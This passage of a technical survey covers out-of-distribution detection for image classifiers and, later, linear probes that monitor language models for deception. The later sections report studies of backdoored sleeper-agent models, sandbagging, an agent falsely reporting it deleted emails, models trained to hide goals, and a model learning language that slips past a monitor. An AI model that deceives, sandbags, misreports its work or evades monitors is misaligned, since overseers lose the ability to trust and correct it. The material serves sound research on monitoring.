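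Adding the residual improved detection on average, but not on every dataset. On ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.929 on ImageNet-O, a set of images that researchers selected to fool OOD detectors, but lowered it from 0.703 to 0.676 on new classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. It also made CIFAR-10 images slightly harder to detect for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. An unfamiliar dog breed, for example, may share the known breeds' typical residual as well as their logits.

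CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 scores in the comparison, but at the usual threshold it still missed an average of 59% of the OOD images (FPR@95). The comparison also favored CORE, because each score that needed training images got only about 13 per ImageNet class, which is enough to estimate one direction but too few for some competitors. The nearest-neighbor score's AUROC on ViT was 0.448 with that many images and 0.778 with the full training set. With full training data, CORE kept a small advantage, averaging 0.879 over the three ImageNet networks, compared with 0.863 for a Mahalanobis score on rescaled features. The stronger argument for CORE is that it needs few images and little computation.

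### Unread by one class or by all of them

Yang and colleagues call the residual what the classifier discards, though part of it can still affect the other classes' logits.

Suppose the three-feature network has a third class with weights (0, 1, 0). The input (5, 2, 0) now gets a third logit of 2, while (5, 0, 2) gets a third logit of 0. The first class's probability is 95.3% for one and 99.3% for the other. The residuals are the same as before, but now they affect the output. (They also affect the energy, so the two halves of CORE don't use strictly separate information. On the Wide ResNet they had a correlation of 0.49 for normal images.)

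The share of feature directions that have no effect on the predicted probabilities depends on the number of features and classes. It is at least 81% in ResNet-18 and 85% in the Wide ResNet, because these networks have only 100 classes. For ResNet-50 it is 51%. Swin has 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, so only 25 directions, or about 2%, are guaranteed to have no effect. ViT has 768 features, so the weight vectors of its 1,000 classes can span the entire feature space, leaving no direction unused.

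If CORE worked by recovering what the classifier doesn't use, the residual should help most in the networks that leave the largest share of their features unread. Instead, the residual alone did worse than the energy score in the two networks with the largest unread share, and its biggest leads were in the two transformers. Five networks that differ in many ways are too few to settle the question, but the ViT result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the signal comes from discarded features. If ViT's class weights span the feature space, the features can be calculated exactly from the 1,000 logits. In that case the classifier already uses the information, and the monitor underweights it because the energy score reduces those logits to a single number.

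Reading can also be a matter of degree. Zöngür and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to W, which finds perpendicular directions in the feature space and measures how much a step along each one changes the logits. They then divide the directions into a strongly read group and a weakly read group, placing the cutoff so that the two parts of a training image's features have about the same length on average. The weakly read group includes the null space but doesn't require one to exist. On ResNet-50, they scored images by their similarity to training images, using different parts of the features:

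| Part of the features | AUROC, OOD images near the training data | AUROC, OOD images far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly read | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| All | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Weakly read | 0.675 | 0.927 |

The weakly read part was the best for images far from the training data and the worst for images near it. This matches CORE's losses on similar classes. To tell a new dog breed from the known ones, a monitor probably needs the same features the classifier uses to tell the known breeds apart. Zöngür and colleagues therefore combine the weakly read part with an energy score computed from the strongly read part. The combination scored 0.842 on near images and 0.970 on far ones.

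A developer can also reserve a subspace in advance that the prediction does not use. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains a network to keep normal inputs within a subspace that has one dimension per class, inside a feature space with several times as many dimensions. The method relies on out-of-distribution inputs landing mostly in the rest of the space, which training on normal inputs doesn't guarantee.

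### Features that training has flattened

None of these methods can recover information missing from the features z, because they all calculate their scores from z. If a foreign image also produces the features (5, 2, 0), its residual has the normal length and direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original network's features limit ViM.

Two accounts of what training does to the unread directions lead to different expectations. Zöngür and colleagues argue that because the loss doesn't depend on these directions, the features along them stay much as the random starting weights made them. Random features can distinguish images quite well, which would explain why the weakly read part detects foreign ones. In the other account, training also affects the features along the unread directions, because it changes the earlier layers, all of which they share with the rest of the features.

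Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) that training on a single domain suppresses the feature directions that the prediction does not use. They illustrate this with a linear encoder in which a penalty on large weights removes every weight that doesn't help separate the classes. A foreign input that differs from normal inputs only in directions irrelevant to the classes then produces exactly the same features as they do.

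Their experiments suggest that each account fits some networks. They trained ResNet-50 on eight narrow datasets, such as satellite images and microscope slides. On six of them, the features effectively varied along only about as many directions as there were classes. The other two datasets were photographs of rocks and of garbage. Images within a class differed a lot in these, and the features varied along many more directions.

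Even so, the suppression was incomplete. In 38 of 40 training runs, images from other domains still had more of their features outside the main subspace, on average, than normal images did. Yang and colleagues claim only that the standard scores are insensitive to this signal, not that no score could have recovered it. ViM wrongly flagged 26% of the normal images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the images from other domains.

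They then retrained the networks to also predict the part of a more broadly trained network's features that doesn't separate the classes. ViM's false-alarm rate at the same catch rate fell to 16%, and its AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.953. The formula for the score was the same both times, so the improvement came from the features.

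## Adding a second encoder that was not trained on the task

When the task model's encoder has dropped information that a monitor needs, the monitor can run a second, more broadly trained network on the same input, so the task model doesn't have to be retrained.

### Domain filtering

*Domain Feature Collapse*, which contains the theorem about single-domain training, proposes a simple version of this called domain filtering. The second encoder is a small DINOv2 model, which was trained on a broad collection of images without labels. Yang and colleagues freeze it, so it isn't trained any further.

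Setting up the filter requires the task's training images but no foreign ones. DINOv2 turns each training image into a list of features, and the filter measures the distance from each image to its 50th nearest neighbor among the others. The threshold t is the distance that 99% of the training images don't exceed. If d(x) is the same distance for a new image x, the monitor applies two rules in order:

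1. If d(x) > t, reject the image as foreign to the domain.
2. Otherwise, score it with an ordinary detector that reads the task model's features, and reject it if that score is too high.

For a classifier of colon tissue slides, t was about 0.47. A photograph of a house might have a distance of 0.9, so the filter would reject it regardless of the classifier's features. A slide of an unfamiliar colon disease might have a distance of 0.4, so it would pass the filter and the second detector would have to catch it.

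With a filter, a large distance in DINOv2's features is enough to reject an image, and the second detector ranks the remaining images as it would on its own. Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but each detector's weakness would make the other less effective where it is strong.

### Results on narrow domains

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on Domain Bench, their benchmark of 11 narrow image collections, including butterflies, satellite images, diseased leaves and yoga poses. For each collection, they held out a random third of the classes, trained a classifier on the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. Images from the held-out classes were the in-domain OOD examples. The out-of-domain images came from eight other collections, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays.

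One of their task models was a ResNet-50 that had learned ImageNet before they fine-tuned it on each narrow task. The average FPR@95 over ten of the collections (all but rocks) was:

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbor | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| ResNet, maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet, nearest neighbor | 64.4% | 25.8% |
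| ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Filter, then ResNet nearest neighbor | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Filter, then ResNet Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 11.8% |

A detector with no information would miss 95% of the foreign images. The softmax score missed 38.9%, which is evidence of a partial loss of information, not the total loss in the theorem. That figure overstates the loss, because the Mahalanobis score missed only 16.2% using the same network's features. More than half of the softmax score's misses were therefore due to the score rather than the features.

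Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of DINOv2 on each task, which gives better evidence that training discards domain information. The nearest-neighbor score missed 0.9% of the out-of-domain images with the frozen network and 25.4% with the fine-tuned one. The architecture and type of score were the same, so the narrow training is the likely cause. But fine-tuning helped detect new classes in the same domain, lowering the miss rate from 79.7% to 61.9%.

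The frozen features did poorly on average on in-domain classes, but their results varied widely. For new butterfly species, their AUROC was 0.530, barely above chance, compared with 0.863 for the ResNet's softmax score. For new types of clothing, the frozen features did better than the softmax score, with an AUROC of 0.784 compared with 0.738.

Putting the filter in front of the ResNet's nearest-neighbor detector cut its misses on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and hardly changed its performance on new classes. The filter followed by the Mahalanobis score missed 11.8%, which is puzzling because the filter should reject the same images whichever detector comes second. On the colon slides, this combination missed 6.9%, while the filter followed by ReAct, a method that caps unusually strong activations, missed 0.7%. ReAct by itself was much worse than Mahalanobis there, so the software may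 have combined the two stages less strictly than the paper describes.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the problem affects related domains, since ReAct on the colon classifier missed 41% of chest X-rays and adding the filter reduced this to 0.4%. But the plain softmax score missed only 3.3% of them, so this failure was mostly ReAct's. (The paper's abstract gives a miss rate of 53% for handwritten digits. Its detailed results give 38% for digits with the colon classifier, and 53% for the average over all eight foreign collections.)

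The filter did badly on the rock collection, where the combination with nearest neighbor still missed 52.5% of out-of-domain images. Outliers in the training set, such as a kitchen with a marble countertop, had pushed the threshold up to about 1.78. Lowering it to keep 98% of training images instead of 99% cut the misses to 27.9%. The frozen features alone missed only 6.6% at the usual threshold, which keeps 95%, so they did contain the information needed to detect out-of-domain images.

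A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. The filter alone flags about 1% of normal images at the 99% setting and 2% at the 98% setting, and the second detector adds more. An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand images would need a higher threshold, which works well only if the training set has few outliers.

### New classes that resemble the known ones

In practice, new classes from the same domain may be more common than images from other domains. A medical dataset can't include diseases that appear after its creation, and a new disease may look much like the old ones. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* introduces the Adjacent OOD benchmark for such cases. Yang and colleagues randomly held out a quarter of the classes in datasets of seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. They did this three times and averaged the results.

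They compared an ordinary supervised classifier with several detectors that don't use the task's labeled images. SimCLR learns without labels to recognize altered copies of the same photograph, and here it trained on the same narrow collections. CLIPN is a zero-shot detector, meaning that it needs only the names of the known classes. It builds on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The AUROCs were:

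| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, maximum softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbor | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" rule | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |
| CLIPN, maximum softmax probability | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |

SimCLR's features were nearly useless for detecting a new expression, but they separated faces from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. A benchmark that used only images like CIFAR-10's would have hidden the problem. The supervised classifier detected new expressions better than SimCLR did, but it still missed 88% of them at the usual threshold.

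Yang and colleagues attribute CLIPN's uneven results to its training captions. Many captions named a dish or the make and model of a car, whereas images with "angry" in the caption often didn't show a face (one showed a fist). The researchers based this explanation on examples and didn't test it by changing the captions. It is plausible, however, and would explain why the rule that worked best on cars and food did worse than chance on faces.

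A broadly trained encoder also misses some features, and which ones it misses depends on what its training rewarded. DINOv2 easily distinguishes a butterfly from an X-ray but often can't distinguish one butterfly species from another. The butterfly classifier has the opposite strengths, so the two work well together. If neither network's training required it to detect some property, the combination can miss it too.

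### Foundation models as detectors

The choice of second encoder therefore matters. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six frozen foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks, with ImageNet as the normal data. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbor score missed an average of 29% of the images in four standard out-of-distribution collections. SigCLIP, which learned from captions, missed 54%, even with the best of four scores. The researchers suggest that because a caption describes an image as a whole, learning from captions does little to make a network retain detail.

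Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, and detection got worse on three of the four collections. ImageNet covers a broad domain, so leaving the second encoder frozen may also be better outside the specialized tasks in Domain Bench.

Newer and larger encoders have narrowed the gap on new classes that resemble known ones. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, in three sizes. Their simplest detector is a Mahalanobis score without class labels, which uses one average and one covariance matrix for all the training features. Its AUROCs were:

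| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of new classes close to ImageNet's.

They compared this detector with a more elaborate one, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features. The diffusion model estimates s(z), the direction and steepness with which the probability density of normal features rises around z (strictly, the gradient of its logarithm). The detector then computes

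T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves downward at z. For a standard bell curve in many dimensions, T is close to 1 for typical samples. Real features needn't give 1, so the detector learns the usual range of T from normal inputs and flags values outside it.

The two detectors' average AUROCs on the ImageNet-200 tests differed by 0.093 with the small encoder and by 0.005 with the large one. The choice of score, which mattered a lot for ordinary classifiers, may therefore matter less when the encoder is very good. Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two kinds of detector.

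Larger encoders didn't always help. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 fell from 0.997 to 0.983 as DINOv3 got larger. The researchers also tested language models on requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support, and the AUROC was 0.791 with BERT, an older model, and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. But BERT was slightly better at telling one collection of texts from others, with an AUROC of 0.965 compared with Qwen3's 0.951.

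Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale because, even in a larger model, having unusual features isn't the same as coming from a different distribution. DINOv3's results suggest that this mismatch causes fewer errors as encoders improve, but the AUROC on SSB-hard is still only 0.865, so their objection remains plausible.

### Whether the encoder has already seen the "novel" inputs

A foundation model's training data may include images that a benchmark treats as novel. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining, and warns that this can inflate detection scores.

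For many uses, such overlap is harmless. The airplane has to be novel only to the cat–dog classifier, and the monitor benefits from a second encoder that already has features for airplanes. The overlap matters when a benchmark score is used to predict how well the monitor will detect something absent from all training data, such as a new disease. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra classes suggests that broad training can help even then, but a benchmark with overlap will probably overstate how much.

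Yang and colleagues address this concern in *Domain Feature Collapse* with the colon slides and chest X-rays, which they describe as unseen by DINOv2. The frozen features missed only 0.1% of the X-rays. This is weak evidence, because they didn't check DINOv2's training data and color slides are easy to tell from gray X-rays.

Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by making new images. ICONIC-444 contains 3.1 million photographs of small objects, such as nuts, grains and bits of glass, falling through an industrial sorting machine. On tasks such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart, larger pretrained networks were not clearly better at detecting OOD objects than small networks trained from scratch. However, they fine-tuned all the pretrained networks except CLIP, and fine-tuning damaged DINOv2 in the other experiments. They don't report testing frozen DINOv2 features.

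### What a second encoder costs

In Krumpl and colleagues' timings, a ResNet-18 took 2.4 milliseconds per image and a small vision transformer, similar in size to the filter's DINOv2, took 3.7. Running one after the other would take about 2.5 times as long as running the ResNet-18 alone, not counting the nearest-neighbor search. Adding CLIP instead, which took 12.7 milliseconds, would take about six times as long. This might be acceptable in a hospital but not on a fast sorting line.

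The monitor adds much less overhead if the task model is a frozen foundation model, because it can reuse that model's features. Barkley and colleagues report that ReSCOPED adds about 8 million parameters and 5.4 milliseconds to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. ReSCOPED can score a request before the model starts generating an answer, so an operator could reject an unsuitable request at that point.

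Another option that takes little extra compute is to read more layers of the task model. Krumpl and colleagues tested GRAM, which uses correlations between features at intermediate layers, on small networks trained only on images from the sorting machine. At the usual threshold, GRAM missed almost none of the photographs from unrelated collections such as ImageNet, while the softmax score missed 57%. The sorting machine's plain blue background probably made these photographs easy to detect. Even so, the result shows that a narrowly trained network can retain enough information for a monitor to recognize images from a foreign domain without a second encoder.

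GRAM was much less reliable on objects from the sorting machine. It missed 36% of unfamiliar foods at the usual threshold, and 55% at a threshold that keeps 99% of normal items. With a ResNet-18 trained on almonds, it let through 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. An encoder trained on everyday photographs might well distinguish a cigarette butt from an almond, which would make the extra milliseconds worthwhile.

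## How deception probes work and how much they catch

A large language model very likely already has features related to honesty, so people monitoring it for deception usually start with those instead of adding a second encoder. The difficulty is finding weights that pick these features out from thousands of others. A deception probe learns its weights from examples that someone must first label as honest or deceptive, whereas most novelty scores for images need only normal data.

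### Building a probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that several later papers reuse. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues set out its steps in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

Researchers first collect examples by inserting a short factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's answer in two conversations. One conversation opens with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other uses the same instruction with "a deceptive" in place of "an honest". The answer is the same in both, so any difference in the model's activations on it must come from the instruction. The researchers also drop the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement, because those tend to reveal whether the statement is true.

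Next, they record the activations at one layer. Each remaining token gives a list h of several thousand numbers, and they rescale each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fit a logistic regression, the baseline probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026):

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w holds one weight per number and b is a constant. Fitting sets w and b so that tokens after the deceptive instruction get high probabilities and tokens after the honest one get low probabilities. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting, a risk with thousands of weights and only about 200 facts.

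Suppose there are two features, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets a raw score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, or a probability of 82%. A token with activations (0.2, 0.4) gets a raw score of −1, or 27%. The monitor scores a whole response by averaging the raw scores of its tokens, so a response made of these two tokens gets 0.25.

The last step is to use normal traffic to set the threshold above which the probe flags a response. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) run the probe on responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and pick the score that 1% of those responses exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 1% for conversations like Alpaca's, but the rate may differ on other traffic.

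### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the contrast

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which of these choices matter. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The instructions mattered just as much in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemma, they tried only three layers, none of them early, so they may have underestimated how much a bad layer can lower AUROC.

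Still, other work also suggests that probes can work at many different layers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies by four large models, adding the large models' hidden layers one at a time, from the output inward. The first layer they added raised the AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each later one raised it by 0.01 or less.

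The choice of tokens probably matters more for long texts than for short answers. If a ten-token lie in a 200-token report scores 4 points above the rest, it raises the average by only 0.2. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, and a longer text has more chances to contain one.

Another option is to ask the model afterward whether it told the truth, so that the evidence appears at a known place in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues fill in the model's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

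The contrast between the instructions matters most because it defines what the probe looks for. On the part of MASK that concerns well-known facts, the probe with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. MASK is a benchmark of scenarios that put models under pressure to lie, and instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the results, which inflates its score. In one MASK scenario, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully about software problems with the 737 MAX, and the standard probe flagged the answer. The researchers suggest that this probe may react when a speaker departs from what the role calls for, even by telling the truth.

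### Models with planted triggers

Some early results were very good. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024.

The researchers built the probe from two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each coding question by how far its last token's activations lay along that direction, before the model had written any code. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned years or programming. Probes built from several similar questions also had AUROCs above 0.99.

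The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behavior, as it should. But the contrast didn't have to be about danger or helpfulness. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (Finding that one required labeled examples of the trigger, so it wouldn't have been a usable monitor.)

The arrangement of the activations helps explain these results. In the middle layers, the first principal component for coding questions closely matched whether the trigger was present. The separation was weak in early layers and faded toward the output. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year, hardly separated along this component. The component therefore seems to reflect what the model is about to do more than the date in the prompt.

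A planted trigger may be unusually easy for a probe to detect because training made recognizing it part of the model's task. Training rewarded the model for switching between two behaviors on a single cue, and a strong internal signal for which behavior comes next is a natural way to do that. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior might have no such switch, or might spread the relevant information over many weaker features. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility but did not settle it.

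### Role-play, insider trading and sandbagging

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used tests that come closer to deception with an apparent purpose. In their role-play test, a model plays characters in situations that encourage lying. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot that receives a confidential tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. In the sandbagging test, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation.

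Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. When they used the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on sandbagging was 0.518, barely better than chance. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than the original model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the responses were also different, so this is not an exact replication. But a developer can't assume the recipe will work on a new model without testing it.

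Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive role-play responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold was supposed to be the score that 1% of normal responses exceed, where a response's score is the average of its token scores. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the intended threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses.

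The mistake lowered the threshold and made the probe catch more. This is surprising because scores for single tokens usually vary more than averages do, which would raise a threshold set on pooled tokens. One possible explanation is that the highest-scoring normal responses were short. If 20 of 1,000 normal responses are five tokens long and score high, while the rest are 100 tokens long and score low, the short ones make up 2% of the responses but only 0.1% of the tokens. A threshold based on tokens would then flag all 20, twice as many as intended.

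### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* tests agents on tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The agents aren't told to lie, but they face pressures such as a notice from management, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Another language model compares each agent's report with the record of what happened and labels misleading reports as falsification, concealment or equivocation.

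The probe for falsification is a logistic regression on one layer, and a run's score is its highest token score. A second detector raises the alarm if any of three probes does, one for each kind of deception. Their results were:

| Share of neutral turns flagged | Runs with falsification caught | Runs with any kind caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
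| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

The falsification probe's catch rates are uncertain because they come from only 37 deceptive runs. A standard 95% interval runs from about 41% to 71% at the 2% setting, and from about 9% to 34% at the 1% setting. The broader detector catches less at the same false-alarm rate, probably because its three probes have more chances to raise a false alarm and so need stricter thresholds.

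The thresholds are based on false alarms per turn, but catches are counted per run, and a run averages 16 turns. If each turn of an honest run had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 28% of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one. The actual share is at most about 5%, assuming that the probe's AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs by their highest score. That AUROC leaves an area of 0.021 above the curve that plots catches against false alarms. At a threshold where the probe misses 43.2% of deceptive runs, that area is at least 0.432 times the share of honest runs flagged, so the share can't exceed 0.021/0.432.

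The share of such alarms that are correct depends on how often the agent deceives. The auditing model judged about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, but under 2% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. If the 2% setting caught 57% of deceptive runs and flagged 5% of honest ones for every agent, about four in five alarms about Gemini would be correct, compared with about one in six for GPT-6 Astra.

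### Whose activations the probe reads

In this experiment, the agent that misreported its work was Gemini, whose weights are not public. The researchers therefore fed Gemini's transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on GLM's activations as it processed the text.

GLM had no access to Gemini's internal state, so the probe must have detected something GLM derived from the transcript, perhaps a contradiction between a report of success and an earlier error message. Such contradictions are a useful signal under this labeling scheme because a report counts as falsification only if the record contradicts it. The result therefore supports probing a second model's activations as it reads a transcript, but it isn't evidence that Gemini's activations contain a sign of deception that the text lacks.

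Goyal and colleagues measured how much a model's activations help detect deception beyond what its text provides. In their data, the user asks whether a statement is true, and the operator has instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With 3,000 training transcripts, their detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one hidden layer and only 100 training transcripts, the AUROC was 0.92.

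This comparison probably overstates the advantage of activations. The detector saw the text only as compressed word counts, whereas a capable language model could read it properly. And as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, what their probes learned may partly reflect the instruction to lie, which the text-only detector never saw. (On kinds of lie absent from training, even detectors with full access averaged only 0.67.)

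The same concern applies to one of the best results for probes on agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed agents to carry out a hidden side task along with their assigned one. They compared probes with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcript, with false alarms set at 1% of innocent steps. Of the steps from the start of the sabotage onward, their best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3 did. But Kimi K3 didn't see the agent's standing instructions, which included the side task. The agent had processed those instructions, so its activations could carry traces of them. An agent whose bad goal came from training would have no such instructions to leave traces.

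A better test uses text that contains no clues to the deception. In the earlier experiment, for example, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one denial was false. The probe could tell the denials apart, so some of the signal must lie outside the text, at least in models trained to have such a goal.

### What counts as deception

Every catch rate depends on the labels being right. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label is a claim about what a model believes and is trying to achieve.

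A model can mislead without planning to. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for disfavoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have left it with a habit of describing some people harshly. A good detector of strategic deception should flag the first case and perhaps not the second, even though the model's output is the same in both.

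Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its posture and tone of voice, as in a short story. When told after MASK scenarios that it could stop role-playing, the model almost always described itself as Gemini again. When Smith and colleagues asked who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have lied as an actor does on stage, without trying to fool anyone.

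The use of role-play in both training and testing undermines much of the evidence for deception probes. The standard training instructions begin with the word "Pretend", and the insider-trading test asks a model to play a trading bot named Alpha. A probe could therefore learn to detect role-play and still appear to detect deception in the test. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction, as one would expect if it had learned to detect role-play.

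A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, and changed its answer only when given strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the role easily. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake, but a test that compares the statement with Gemini's usual answer would count it as a lie.

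Even simpler labels can be wrong. One popular test counts a model as lying if it gives a wrong answer about a dangerous subject after answering correctly in neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check these labels, and its labels differed for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. The second model also makes mistakes. If it were always right, though, a perfect lie detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.77 on this test, the average of the two agreement rates (66% and 87%), and a probe that scored 0.95 would have to be detecting something other than lying.

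*AgentDecept* judges only whether a report misleads the user, given what the agent had observed, and makes no claims about intent. This is a sensible target for anyone who relies on such reports. However, the benchmark can't establish whether a probe detects an intention to deceive, since a careless agent and a scheming one could get the same label.

### Labeling false statements instead of intent

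The best answer to these problems so far is to label whether a model states something it believes to be false, rather than whether it intends to deceive, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. They count the model as believing a statement is false if the conversation has already established the truth, if the model tells the truth once the pressure to lie is gone, or if it couldn't have done well in training without learning the truth.

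Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all built so that the conversation shows which statements are false. They then tested the probes on lies that a reader can't identify from the text. In one test, they kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added an answer key as a hint, pointing to a different choice, and kept responses that didn't mention the key. The probe scored a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the key.

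This design partly answers the objection about changed beliefs. Even if the key led the model to believe that the other choice was correct, so that its answer wasn't a lie, it would still be false to claim that the key made no difference. In the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the strongest type of probe came close to a perfect AUROC. So did a much simpler measure, the probability the model assigned to admitting the key's influence compared with denying it. The test therefore supports the idea that models register such falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a monitor needs hidden activations to detect them.

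Smith and colleagues called this approach promising before Hollinsworth and colleagues tried it, because it is easier to get a model to knowingly say something false than to deceive strategically. They also warned that the approach still requires knowing what the model believes, which can depend on the context.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. A deception probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and flagged 2% of honest answers. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the probe caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. That's plausible, but checking it requires evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. Otherwise, any low score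 could be taken to mean that the model wasn't lying, and the test couldn't show that the probe had failed.

Cooney and colleagues looked for such evidence in the models' written reasoning. They trained 13 models to reason openly about a secret but deny it in their answers. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is a woman uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, and then denies knowing her gender. The standard probe's median AUROC was 0.91 when researchers instructed ordinary versions of these models to lie, but 0.75 on the trained versions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of the problem was its threshold, which had been set on everyday conversations and didn't suit these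 models. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used broader training data and larger probes, and got AUROCs above 0.9 on several of these models.

A model's written reasoning can verify only the lies that the model reveals there. As Cooney and colleagues point out, anyone who proves that a model is lying has already detected the lie by some other method, so the test sets may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to cite a lack of alarms from a probe as evidence that a model has no hidden goal. An operator who uses a probe to choose which agent runs a person should review is less affected, since those reviews will show whether the alarms are useful.

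## Which directions carry a deception signal to new situations

A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even when the model's activations still separate those lies from honest answers. A probe learns to use any feature that separates lies from honest answers in its training data, including surface cues such as the word "No" if deceptive replies tend to start with it. If such a cue is stronger in the training data than the features that other lies share, the probe gives the shared features too little weight.

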